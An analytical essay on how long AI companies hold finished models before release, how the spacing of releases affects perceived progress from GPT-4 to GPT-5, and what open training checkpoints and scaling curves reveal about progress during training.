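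The lag between training and release is harder to date for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when news of an internal project called Q* leaked, to the release in September 2024. Secrecy gave OpenAI a commercial advantage because the method behind o1 was valuable. OpenAI apparently assumed, wrongly, that its competitors already knew about the method.

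Ten months is close to the size of the jump in Epoch AI's trend lines when reasoning models arrived, which equaled nearly nine months of progress. Secrecy could account for the whole jump only if Q* was already about as good as o1 in November 2023. Reuters reported at the time that Q* could do mathematics at the level of primary-school pupils, whereas o1 could solve many difficult competition problems. OpenAI therefore probably spent a large part of the ten months turning a promising method into a strong model. Withholding may still have enlarged the jump, because the models OpenAI released in the meantime, such as GPT-4o in May 2024, could have been weaker than its best internal model.

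Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, so the lag between training and release was about two to five months if he meant the original, from June 2024, or six to nine if he meant the improved version, from October. He didn't say whether "training" included post-training or break down the time before release.

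OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, shows how product plans can delay a release. OpenAI announced it in December 2024 and invited outside researchers to apply for safety testing. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that o3 would come out only as part of GPT-5. Altman reversed the decision in April, and OpenAI released o3 that month. The released version differed from the one shown in December, so OpenAI had also developed the model further during the wait.

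| Model | Event from which the lag is counted | Public release | Time between them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Announcement, 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 8.7 months | OpenAI's announcements |
| First Claude | Training of the first version, spring 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 10–12 months | Anthropic |
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months | OpenAI |
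| GPT-4, launch version | Completion, between 30 November 2022 and 10 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 4 days to 3.4 months | Kahn; OpenAI |
| o1 | First reports of Q*, November 2023 | September 2024 | about 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 | June 2024 | 2–5 months | Amodei |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved version | Training, early 2024 | October 2024 | 6–9 months | Amodei |
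| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 3.8 months | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal deployment, early 2026 | April 2026 (test results and limited access) | about 1 month | Buck and Anders |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | End of training data, June 2026 | September 2026 | at most 3 months | Anthropic |

The rows measure different intervals, so their average would be meaningless. GPT-4 appears twice, and its lag falls by at least half when measured from the completion of the launch version instead of the end of pretraining. The o1 row starts from a leak about a research method, and the o3 row starts from a publicity event.

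### Where the months went

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 shows why it is hard to divide a lag into safety testing, further training, product work and waiting. Outside experts began testing the model in August 2022, at about the same time as fine-tuning began. When they found a problem, OpenAI used the results to collect data and retrain the model, then tested it again. The same months therefore count as safety testing and further training. They also count as capability work, because the training also made the model more truthful and useful.

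During the same period, OpenAI planned to launch several chatbots alongside GPT-4, and Microsoft was building the model into Bing. At launch, OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained", capped how much paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-4, and put developers on a waiting list.

OpenAI deliberately delayed GPT-4's release to some extent. It gave the risk of accelerating a race between companies as one reason for the six months of preparation. Expert forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk, but OpenAI went ahead without explaining in the system card why it had rejected the longer delay. The length of the deliberate delay is unknown, because no published source shows when GPT-4 would have been ready if OpenAI had cared only about speed. The launch roughly matched the plan from November, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI held back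 a finished GPT-4 for months to find a better commercial moment.

Commercial pressure can shorten a lag too. OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did because it feared its rivals. Buck and Anders think the same pressure now makes companies release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing, and that OpenAI probably couldn't hold back a leading model for seven months any more. They expect the pressure to weaken if one company gets far ahead, for instance because its models speed up its own research. That company could then keep its best models for internal use, and its lag would grow.

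### Shorter tests in 2025, and some delays in 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. People familiar with the process said testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had made evaluation faster. It had been working on this for years, and had built automatic tests for GPT-4 to compare checkpoints faster during training.

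Shorter testing does not always mean a shorter lag between training and release. If a company tests checkpoints while training continues, a month of tests may add only a few days to the lag, while a week of tests on the final version will delay release by a week if everything else is ready. The reports from 2025 are good evidence that testers had less time, but weaker evidence about how long finished models stayed private.

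The evidence of longer waits in 2026 comes from individual models. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had missed safety thresholds, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to everyone. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, more than some testers reportedly got with o3 but far fewer than GPT-4's testers had. These cases don't establish that the typical testing period has grown again.

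Lags may have shrunk somewhat over the longer run. GPT-4 was released a little over seven months after pretraining, and Mythos 5.1 at most three months after its latest training data. If lags across the industry fell by the same amount, about four and a half months, between March 2023 and September 2026, public progress would have looked roughly 11% faster than internal progress. This estimate of the trend is generous, because it compares one model from each of two companies and measures their lags from different stages. A similar fall could still matter a great deal for a single release if it happened all at once.

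### Why knowledge cutoffs are a poor substitute

The lag between finishing a model and releasing it is hard to measure because companies publish knowledge cutoffs much more often than completion dates. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024 and a release date of 7 August 2025 on its page *GPT-5*. The just over ten months between those dates include any remaining pretraining, all of the post-training and all of the final tests, so they don't show how long OpenAI had a finished GPT-5 before releasing it.

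Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, about 11 months before pretraining ended. Treating that cutoff as the completion date would give a lag of around 17 months, which is more than twice the time from the end of pretraining to release and at least five times the true lag of the launch version.

A cutoff also stays the same when a company improves a model through post-training. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* gives October 2023 as the end of the model's pretraining data, and OpenAI's developer documentation lists the same cutoff for o1. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1, which is much better at reasoning, in September. The cutoff dates alone would suggest that OpenAI made no progress between the two models and just waited four months longer to release o1.

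The word "cutoff" is misleading, because later data can enter during post-training. OpenAI refined GPT-4 with ratings and corrections from ChatGPT users more than a year after the model's nominal cutoff of September 2021, but this feedback did not give it broad knowledge of recent events.

Longer training runs make data cutoffs a worse guide to how long developers hold finished models. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, a three-month run becomes a run of about eight months after three years. If developers collect most of their data before a run begins, the time between cutoff and release will grow by about five months even if they release every finished model immediately. Epoch AI expects this growth to end when runs reach around nine months, possibly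 in 2027, because beyond that length a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods.

The time from cutoff to release still sets an upper limit on the lag. That limit is three months for Mythos 5.1, which rules out a long lag, and ten months for GPT-5, which leaves room for either a short lag or a long one.

### Which dates become public

Companies often publish an internal date because it helps them make a point. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4's August date in a safety document, where long preparation made the company look careful. Anthropic mentioned Claude's early training to show its restraint. Amodei gave a training date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet while arguing that the Chinese company DeepSeek had only matched American models from many months before. An earlier date strengthened his argument. The Q* leak attracted attention because the project seemed important, though it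 did not help OpenAI make a point.

Short lags are probably more common than the documented cases suggest, because a company that releases a model two weeks after finishing it has much less reason to publicise the lag. Buck and Anders also chose GPT-4 and o1 as big examples of private knowledge, not typical ones.

The table also leaves out models still in private use, because a release lag can't be measured until the company releases the model. Anthropic's unreleased Model 1 and Model 2 might have some of the longest lags if measured to the present day. Because short lags often go unreported and the longest have not ended, the documented cases give a rough range, from days to about a year, but no reliable average.

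## What happens when the same amount of progress is released in one step or in many

Companies seldom reveal how long a finished model waited before release, but how they divide their progress among releases is public. METR's time horizon rose 36-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when OpenAI released few models, and 25-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when it released many, by Epoch AI's count. People saw GPT-4 as a leap, but many called GPT-5 incremental.

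### From GPT-3 to GPT-4, and from GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-4 came out 33.5 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 28.8 months after GPT-4. The time horizon doubled about every 6.5 months over the first interval and about every 6.2 months over the second. Progress was, if anything, slightly faster in the period before GPT-5, even though that release disappointed people.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an August 2025 newsletter article, describes how differently people received GPT-4 and GPT-5. Soon after GPT-4's release, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in frontier research. When GPT-5 came out, New Scientist wrote that its modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

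The table shows each model that raised OpenAI's best time horizon, using METR's original measurements as Epoch AI lists them. The last column gives the rise each model would have made at the average pace from GPT-3 to GPT-5, one doubling every 6.3 months.

| Model | Release | Days since previous | Time horizon | Rise | Rise at the average pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | – | 9 seconds | – | – |
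| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 656 | 36 seconds | 4.0× | 10.6× |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 364 | 5.4 minutes | 8.9× | 3.7× |
| GPT-4 Turbo, first version | 6 November 2023 | 237 | 8.6 minutes | 1.6× | 2.3× |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 311 | 22 minutes | 2.6× | 3.1× |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 39 minutes | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 120 | 91 minutes | 2.3× | 1.5× |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | 137 minutes | 1.5× | 1.5× |

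The largest single step on the way to GPT-4 was 8.9-fold, and the largest on the way to GPT-5 was 2.6-fold. If OpenAI had released the same GPT-5 with no models between it and GPT-4, the public would have seen one 25-fold step, almost three times the factor by which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. When GPT-5 came out, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, similarly wrote in its newsletter that the model looked like a step change next to the GPT-4 of 2023 but was not one over OpenAI's recent models.

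The thought experiment is a little artificial because releases also affect progress. They bring in money and user feedback, and without its earlier releases OpenAI might have reached GPT-5 later.

Releases from rival companies split the progress after GPT-4 into even smaller steps. Across all companies' models, the largest increase in the record horizon was 2.2-fold, which came when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. GPT-5's horizon was only 21% longer than that of Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier.

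Wide spacing doesn't fully explain GPT-4's step, though. At the average pace, an 8.9-fold rise takes 20 months, but GPT-4 came only 12 months after GPT-3.5. A change in lag can account for about one month of this eight-month jump, and GPT-4's much larger training run probably accounts for a good part of the rest. Some of the jump may also be measurement error, because METR tested a version of GPT-3.5 from September 2023. If that version's score is too low, GPT-4's step looks too large and GPT-3.5's own step too small, which would fit the table.

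GPT-5's gain over o3 was almost exactly what the average pace predicts for the 113 days between them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford's trend model predicted a horizon of two hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours (*GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, 2025). METR measured two hours and 17 minutes. The critics had a small point, since the horizon had been doubling about every 109 days since the start of 2024, and at that faster pace GPT-5 should have doubled o3's horizon. But METR's uncertainty range for GPT-5, 67 to 271 minutes, covers both predictions.

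### How far to trust the comparison

Two generations of models are a very small sample, and both ratios depend on the same measurement of GPT-4. If METR overestimated GPT-4's horizon, the rise before GPT-4 was smaller than it looks and the rise afterward was larger.

This seems to have happened. METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested many of the models. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes, so the rise between them became 61-fold. METR did not retest GPT-3, because that would have required significant changes to the software that lets the model use tools. Keeping GPT-3's old score of nine seconds gives a rise of about 23-fold up to GPT-4, though this mixes two sets of tasks. GPT-5's score has since changed again, and Epoch AI now lists it as 203 minutes. The figures of 36 and 25 therefore don't show which generation brought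 more progress, but they do make it hard to argue that the one ending in GPT-5 brought much less.

The difference between the largest steps is also less clear on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the extended version, which goes back to 2021, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 7.2 points, and in September 2024 o1-mini beat OpenAI's previous best model by 7.5. Both figures are rough, since the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 alone is 18 points wide. But o1-mini and its sibling o1-preview caused far less alarm than GPT-4, so people's reactions must depend on more than the size of a step. Obsolete suggests this is partly because reasoning models improved most at programming and mathematics, where progress is "largely illegible" to people outside those fields.

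### Why GPT-5 might have disappointed people anyway

Some of the press coverage relied on tests that GPT-4 had nearly exhausted. When Obsolete asked the New Scientist writer which benchmarks supported the article's verdict, the writer named two, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86%, so another 42-point gain was impossible however OpenAI spaced its releases. Gains were still large on harder tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

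Epoch AI tried to avoid saturation by choosing benchmarks for each generation that were popular at the time and that the earlier model had scored poorly on. This is a fair way to recapture how progress felt, but it makes a large gain likely in both generations, so it can't show that the gains were equal.

The name also hurt GPT-5's reception, because people had spent more than two years using "GPT-5" as shorthand for the next great leap. Wildeford relays a rumour that OpenAI had considered giving the name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, and he thinks o1 would have deserved it most. If OpenAI had called o1 "GPT-5", the name would have gone to the first model line that reasons before answering, and the models' scores would have been the same. OpenAI also had technical trouble at the launch of the actual GPT-5 and angered users by withdrawing its older models without warning.

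GPT-4 may have had an advantage that no later model could repeat. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, but its successors became products that ordinary people could use. A further 25-fold rise in time horizon makes less difference to someone who mostly wants help with emails.

A more serious objection is that progress really had slowed. The computer scientist David Bader argues this in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), calling the recent improvements less dramatic than those of the first releases. Estimates of training computation give him some support. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI used about 68 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, but only about three times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. Epoch AI separately concluded that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025, probably because competition left OpenAI no time for a larger run. Yet capability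 as measured by the time horizon kept doubling at the old rate or faster, because OpenAI had found other ways to improve its models, chiefly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Saturated tests, the name, the troubled launch and fading novelty could each have produced gloomy headlines about GPT-5 even if OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the headlines are weak evidence that the spacing of releases matters. The step sizes are better evidence because they don't depend on how people felt.

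The spacing of competitors' releases affects how large a jump looks. In March 2023, people compared GPT-4 with models that were at least a year old. In August 2025, they compared GPT-5 with models that rivals had released in the previous few months. Even a company that had saved up two years of its own progress would have faced that comparison.

How gradual progress appears also depends on which models a person uses. Charts of record scores show what the keenest customers could use, but Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's users did not pay for it. Many of them had not followed the release of models such as o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-5 gave them a better default model overnight.

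### Announcing a model and letting people use it

OpenAI made an announcement on each of twelve working days from 5 to 20 December 2024. On the first day, it launched the full version of o1 in ChatGPT. On the last day, it presented o3, which only safety testers could use outside the company. Epoch AI lists two dates for o1, 5 December for publication and 17 December for the version that developers could build on.

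Whether a new model looks like a jump can depend on which date is used for it. The released o3 scored 4.4 points above o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is nearly four months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, 120 days after o1, so the gain was almost exactly on trend by release date. But OpenAI had announced o3 only three days after o1, and nearly all of the gain looks like a jump if that date is used. This is only an illustration, since the o3 that OpenAI released was not quite the one it had shown in December 2024.

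According to Wildeford, o3's December results were shocking because they went well beyond what anyone had expected, while its April release was slow and underwhelming. Many of the same people were watching both times, and by April they already knew roughly what o3 could do. This is better evidence about expectations than the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because it involves a single model line and a gap of only four months. It also means that a company can surprise people with a model's results well before releasing the model.

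Models whose files anyone can download have an additional release date. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered access through its own servers that day, but published the files eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of holding back open models, recommends that researchers record four events: the announcement, access through the developer's servers, publication of the files, and use by the groups being studied. The date of server access is usually the right one for a chart of the public record, because outsiders can start testing the model then.

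### Launching several models at once

Companies often release a whole family of models on one day. OpenAI launched GPT-5 together with the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and in July 2026 it launched GPT-5.6 in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. Releasing smaller models alongside a flagship rarely changes the record, because the smaller models would seldom have set one. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 145.9 on Epoch AI's index, a little below o3, which was released almost four months earlier.

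Grouping matters more when the second model is stronger than the first. OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro two months after GPT-5, but it released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each on the same day as its Pro version. GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record by 3.2 points in April 2026. If OpenAI had launched the standard GPT-5.5 alone, the record would have risen by 0.1 points, and the Pro version could have added the other 3.0 later. Progress would then have appeared to stall before jumping, although differences of this size are within the measurement error.

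According to the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5 also consolidated features that OpenAI had developed since GPT-4, including the separate reasoning models. A computer scientist interviewed for *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* said that developers normally make minor changes until they have enough to call the result a major release.

### Do companies time their launches to their rivals'?

Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex minutes apart on 5 February 2026, in what looked like a contest. Both companies were trying to attract professionals beyond programmers, and Constellation Research called the pair "dueling models" in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026).

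Same-day launches by competing companies are more likely than they seem. In Epoch AI's index data, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta launched models on 26 occasions between 1 January and 13 August 2026, counting everything a company released on one day as a single launch. Three pairs of companies shared a date: Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 February, Anthropic and xAI on 17 February, and OpenAI and Meta on 9 July. If the companies had picked working days at random, the expected number of shared dates would be about 1.6. However, 20 of the 26 launches fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday, and none fell on a Monday. Allowing for those habits raises the expected number to about 2.7, so three is roughly what chance would produce.

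This doesn't prove the companies ignore each other. A gap of minutes is much harder to explain by chance than a shared date, unless both companies habitually launch at the same hour. The count would also miss a company that rushed out a model within a week of a rival's. OpenAI did something like this with ChatGPT in 2022, when it feared a competitor would launch first.

The closest statistical study, *Racing to Release* (2026), covers a different market. It examined models that volunteers and small companies had adapted from larger open models and published on the sharing site Hugging Face. Models released after longer development tended to receive fewer "likes", even when the study held a model's potential constant. Models facing more competition also appeared to receive fewer likes, though that result was less stable over time. Developers on the site therefore have a reason to rush. OpenAI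 and Anthropic may not respond to the same incentive, since they have paying customers and long safety tests to consider, and likes matter little to them.

Closely spaced launches also make it harder to tell which model people are reacting to. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users respond to new models, had to limit its before-and-after windows to the shortest gap between any two of a company's releases. It also discarded posts that mentioned models from more than one company.

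### How often companies release models

GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days. The next-longest lead, by o1, lasted 98 days, and the 17 models that have led since GPT-4 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. Some of those changes in the lead were too small to be statistically significant, so a stricter count would give somewhat longer leads.

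The table counts launches by the same five American companies in Epoch AI's data, along with the models that set a new record from GPT-4 onwards.

| Year | Launches | New records | Median days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 1 | – |
| 2024 | 23 | 6 | 62 |
| 2025 | 33 | 7 | 55 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 26 | 4 | 48 |

At the 2026 rate, the five companies would make about 42 launches a year, four times as many as in 2023. The 2023 count may be slightly low because the index leaves out models with too few benchmark results. New records became common in 2024 and have arrived at a similar rate since, while the share of launches that set one has fallen from about a quarter to less than a sixth. Many of the additional launches are small, cheap models or models from companies catching up with the leader. More frequent launches may therefore have smoothed the public record of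 progress considerably in 2024 but only a little since.

The longest gap in the data ended in a small step. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 by 0.3 points, while Epoch AI's trend for models of that type would have given a gain of almost six. GPT-4 had started about three points above the trend line, and Claude 3 Opus arrived nearly three points below it. The intervals around both scores are wide enough that neither distance means much alone. Even so, the case fits poorly with the view that capability builds up steadily inside labs and appears all at once when a model is finally released. OpenAI may have been working on cheaper models during that year or holding back its best ones, and its rivals may simply have needed the time to catch up.

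Each company advances less often than the industry as a whole. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used Epoch AI's archive to estimate how often eight leading developers advance on 24 benchmarks. Most of the median intervals between advances were 2.6 to 4.8 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the fastest.

The wait for the next model from any developer is short. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to a method and then run it on a model that has not been released yet, which stops them from trying models until one gives the answer they want. This is practical only if new models come out often. Among the models in the study, a researcher who started on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next one, and the longest gap came over the winter holidays. The average wait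 for a model that set a new record on Epoch AI's index was about 24 days over nearly the same period.

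## What training checkpoints show about progress before release

Frontier companies rarely publish scores for the versions they build between releases, but several open projects release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points during training. Researchers can download these copies and test when each ability appeared.

*Pythia* (2023) presented an early collection of this kind. It found no earlier family of models that combined intermediate checkpoints, a record of the data each one had seen, and a consistent design across sizes. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps after a denser series at the start. LLM360, another 2023 project, released checkpoints for two models with 7 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), one trained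 mainly on ordinary text and the other on a mixture with more computer code.

Olmo 3 is a more recent family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, which released every intermediate checkpoint along with the training data and code (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Based on figures in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version has a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 1,400 over 5.93 trillion tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also used checkpoints from two shorter stages that followed. Apertus-8B, another open model, has one about every 210 billion tokens, or around 70 in all. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a maths and search model, tested 54 checkpoints.

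### Smooth averages and abrupt skills

The standard measure of progress during pretraining is the loss, which gets lower as the model gets better at predicting the next token. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra note in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) that the loss falls smoothly for most of training, but individual skills can appear abruptly during this smooth decline.

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied when individual skills appear during training. They tested nine models from the Pythia, LLM360 and OLMo projects on 91 small tasks, using about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training. For each task, they recorded the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold. Copying text came first, followed by simple operations on words, then logic and basic facts about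 the world. Multi-step arithmetic came late. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", mostly came after the simpler tasks they depend on. However, the order was consistent only when the researchers used fixed thresholds, not when they measured each model against its own best score.

Benchmark scores also rose at different rates during the training of ZGCM-1. Its developers tested all 54 checkpoints under the same conditions and found that the gains from further general pretraining became increasingly uneven, so they switched to data aimed at particular skills. Some of their benchmarks had only 50 questions, which gives a standard error of about seven points at 50% accuracy, so a small difference between neighbouring checkpoints means little. The developers averaged groups of five checkpoints to reduce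 this noise.

The loss can hide abrupt changes because it averages over many kinds of text. Suppose a model learns 1,000 equally important skills, each suddenly but at a different time. Each skill contributes a thousandth of the total fall in loss, so the curve looks smooth. Kangaslahti and colleagues found such hidden changes in a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. They split each example's improvement according to the direction in which the model's parameters were moving, then grouped examples that improved at the same time. This revealed when the model learned to carry a digit, which the examples' ordinary loss curves had not. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reported similar hidden transitions in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and noted that widely spaced checkpoints can make separate transitions look simultaneous.

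Scoring can also make gradual improvement look abrupt. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. A benchmark that counts only correct final answers would show almost no progress for a long time and then a steep rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once the loss falls below a certain level, and this kind of scoring could produce that pattern. To see progress earlier, Ettinger and colleagues measured how much probability small models gave to the correct answer, even when the models' answers were no better than guesses.

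METR's time horizon, the task length at which success drops to 50%, avoids some of this problem. If mistakes are independent and the model can't recover from them, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, and one that gets 99.5% right has the same chance on a 138-step task. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so steady improvement in reliability gives a steady curve.

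Epoch AI's index also smooths out jumps in individual skills, because it combines many benchmarks. A sudden gain in one ability may surprise users but barely move the index. A large jump on the index requires many abilities to have improved by the same release.

### How long the climb takes

Olmo 3 gives a timetable for a whole training run, which frontier companies almost never publish. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days. The first finished reasoning model was ready for evaluation about 56 days after training started. They released it, continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

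At that pace, the model trained on more than 120 billion tokens a day. Twenty checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be about ten hours apart, so a skill that goes from absent to reliable between two of them could still have developed over several hours.

The institute's previous 32-billion-parameter model scored 4.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, while Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6%. That improvement took at most 77 days of training. The researchers had already developed the recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and they quickly applied it to the large model. A model's scores can therefore rise above its predecessor's within a few weeks of training, even when the research behind it progressed steadily for months.

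If frontier companies work in the same way, the internal frontier rises unevenly, unlike the steady line in the simple model of release timing. It would rise quickly while a new large model overtakes the old one and more slowly in between. Further post-training can make the rise more even. Olmo 3.1 is a small-scale example, since its predecessor was an intermediate version from the same reinforcement learning run.

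### Late gains that earlier checkpoints understate

Some of the improvement in a training run comes at the end, when developers lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's parameters. Large steps make fast progress but keep overshooting the best values, while smaller ones let the parameters settle. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the final rate was a tenth of the peak.

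A checkpoint from the middle of a run has missed this final settling. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *EvoLM*. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one on 20 billion tokens and the other on 40 billion, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. They also took checkpoints at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens from a run of 160 billion. All four models got the same brief further training on example answers before attempting the easiest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems.

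| Model | General tests | Easiest MATH problems, one try | Easiest MATH problems, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 2.8% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

The complete runs scored only about a third of a point higher on the general tests, but at 40 billion tokens the complete run solved nearly twice as many of the maths problems within 16 tries. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing learning-rate decay and to repeated data in the complete runs. The models were tiny and could barely do the maths, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to a frontier model, though larger models would probably show a gap in the same direction.

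A company's own chart of raw checkpoint scores may therefore make the improvement late in training look more sudden than it was. Engineers could have taken a checkpoint from several weeks earlier, trained it briefly at a lower learning rate, and got a better model than its raw score suggested. Outsiders who obtained the raw scores would need to know where each checkpoint fell in the learning-rate schedule before they could compare it with a released model.

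Developers also save some of their best data for late in training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 160 billion tokens of general text scored 6% on a set of school maths problems. After a further 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematical, it scored 21%. The corresponding stage for the large Olmo 3 model used 100 billion tokens and took about a day and a half, including merging and evaluating the results. A sudden late improvement in mathematics or programming may come from the data chosen for that stage, even if progress during general pretraining was slow and steady.

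### Reinforcement learning along a curve

Reinforcement learning can follow a smooth curve too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on training runs, mostly on maths problems. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training data, with 16 attempts at each. Apart from the very beginning of training, the share of correct answers, R, fitted the equation

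R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

C is the amount of computation so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model makes half its total gain by M, two-thirds by 2M and four-fifths by 4M. On a constant number of chips, improvement would then be fastest at the start and slow down throughout training.

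When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, it closely predicted the next 50,000. It also worked for a larger model. A company with a stable recipe could therefore estimate early in a run where the score would end up.

The model's performance ceiling varied with the recipe, which leaves room for sudden progress between runs. One small technical fix, doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a company may not know which recipe is best until it has used a lot of computing time on each.

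More recent work found limits to how far such curves can predict. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained open models with 12 and 14 billion parameters. Their fitted curves predicted performance later in training better for some mixes of training data and test subjects than for others. Training on maths also changed other abilities, and the changes differed between models. On many tasks, it raised the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt but lowered the share it could solve within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, the 14-billion-parameter model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

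A later checkpoint is therefore not always better. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, performance dropped drastically with more than 300,000 training examples because the models' answers grew too long for the available space. A company can go back to an earlier checkpoint when this happens. Its best internal model would then be as capable as before, even though the newest version was worse.

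### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

OpenAI knew roughly how well GPT-4 would predict text before it had finished training the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted their final losses with the equation

L(C) = aC^b + c.

C is again the amount of computation, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove. The exponent b is negative, so each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the rest of the loss by the same proportion. The smaller models each used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

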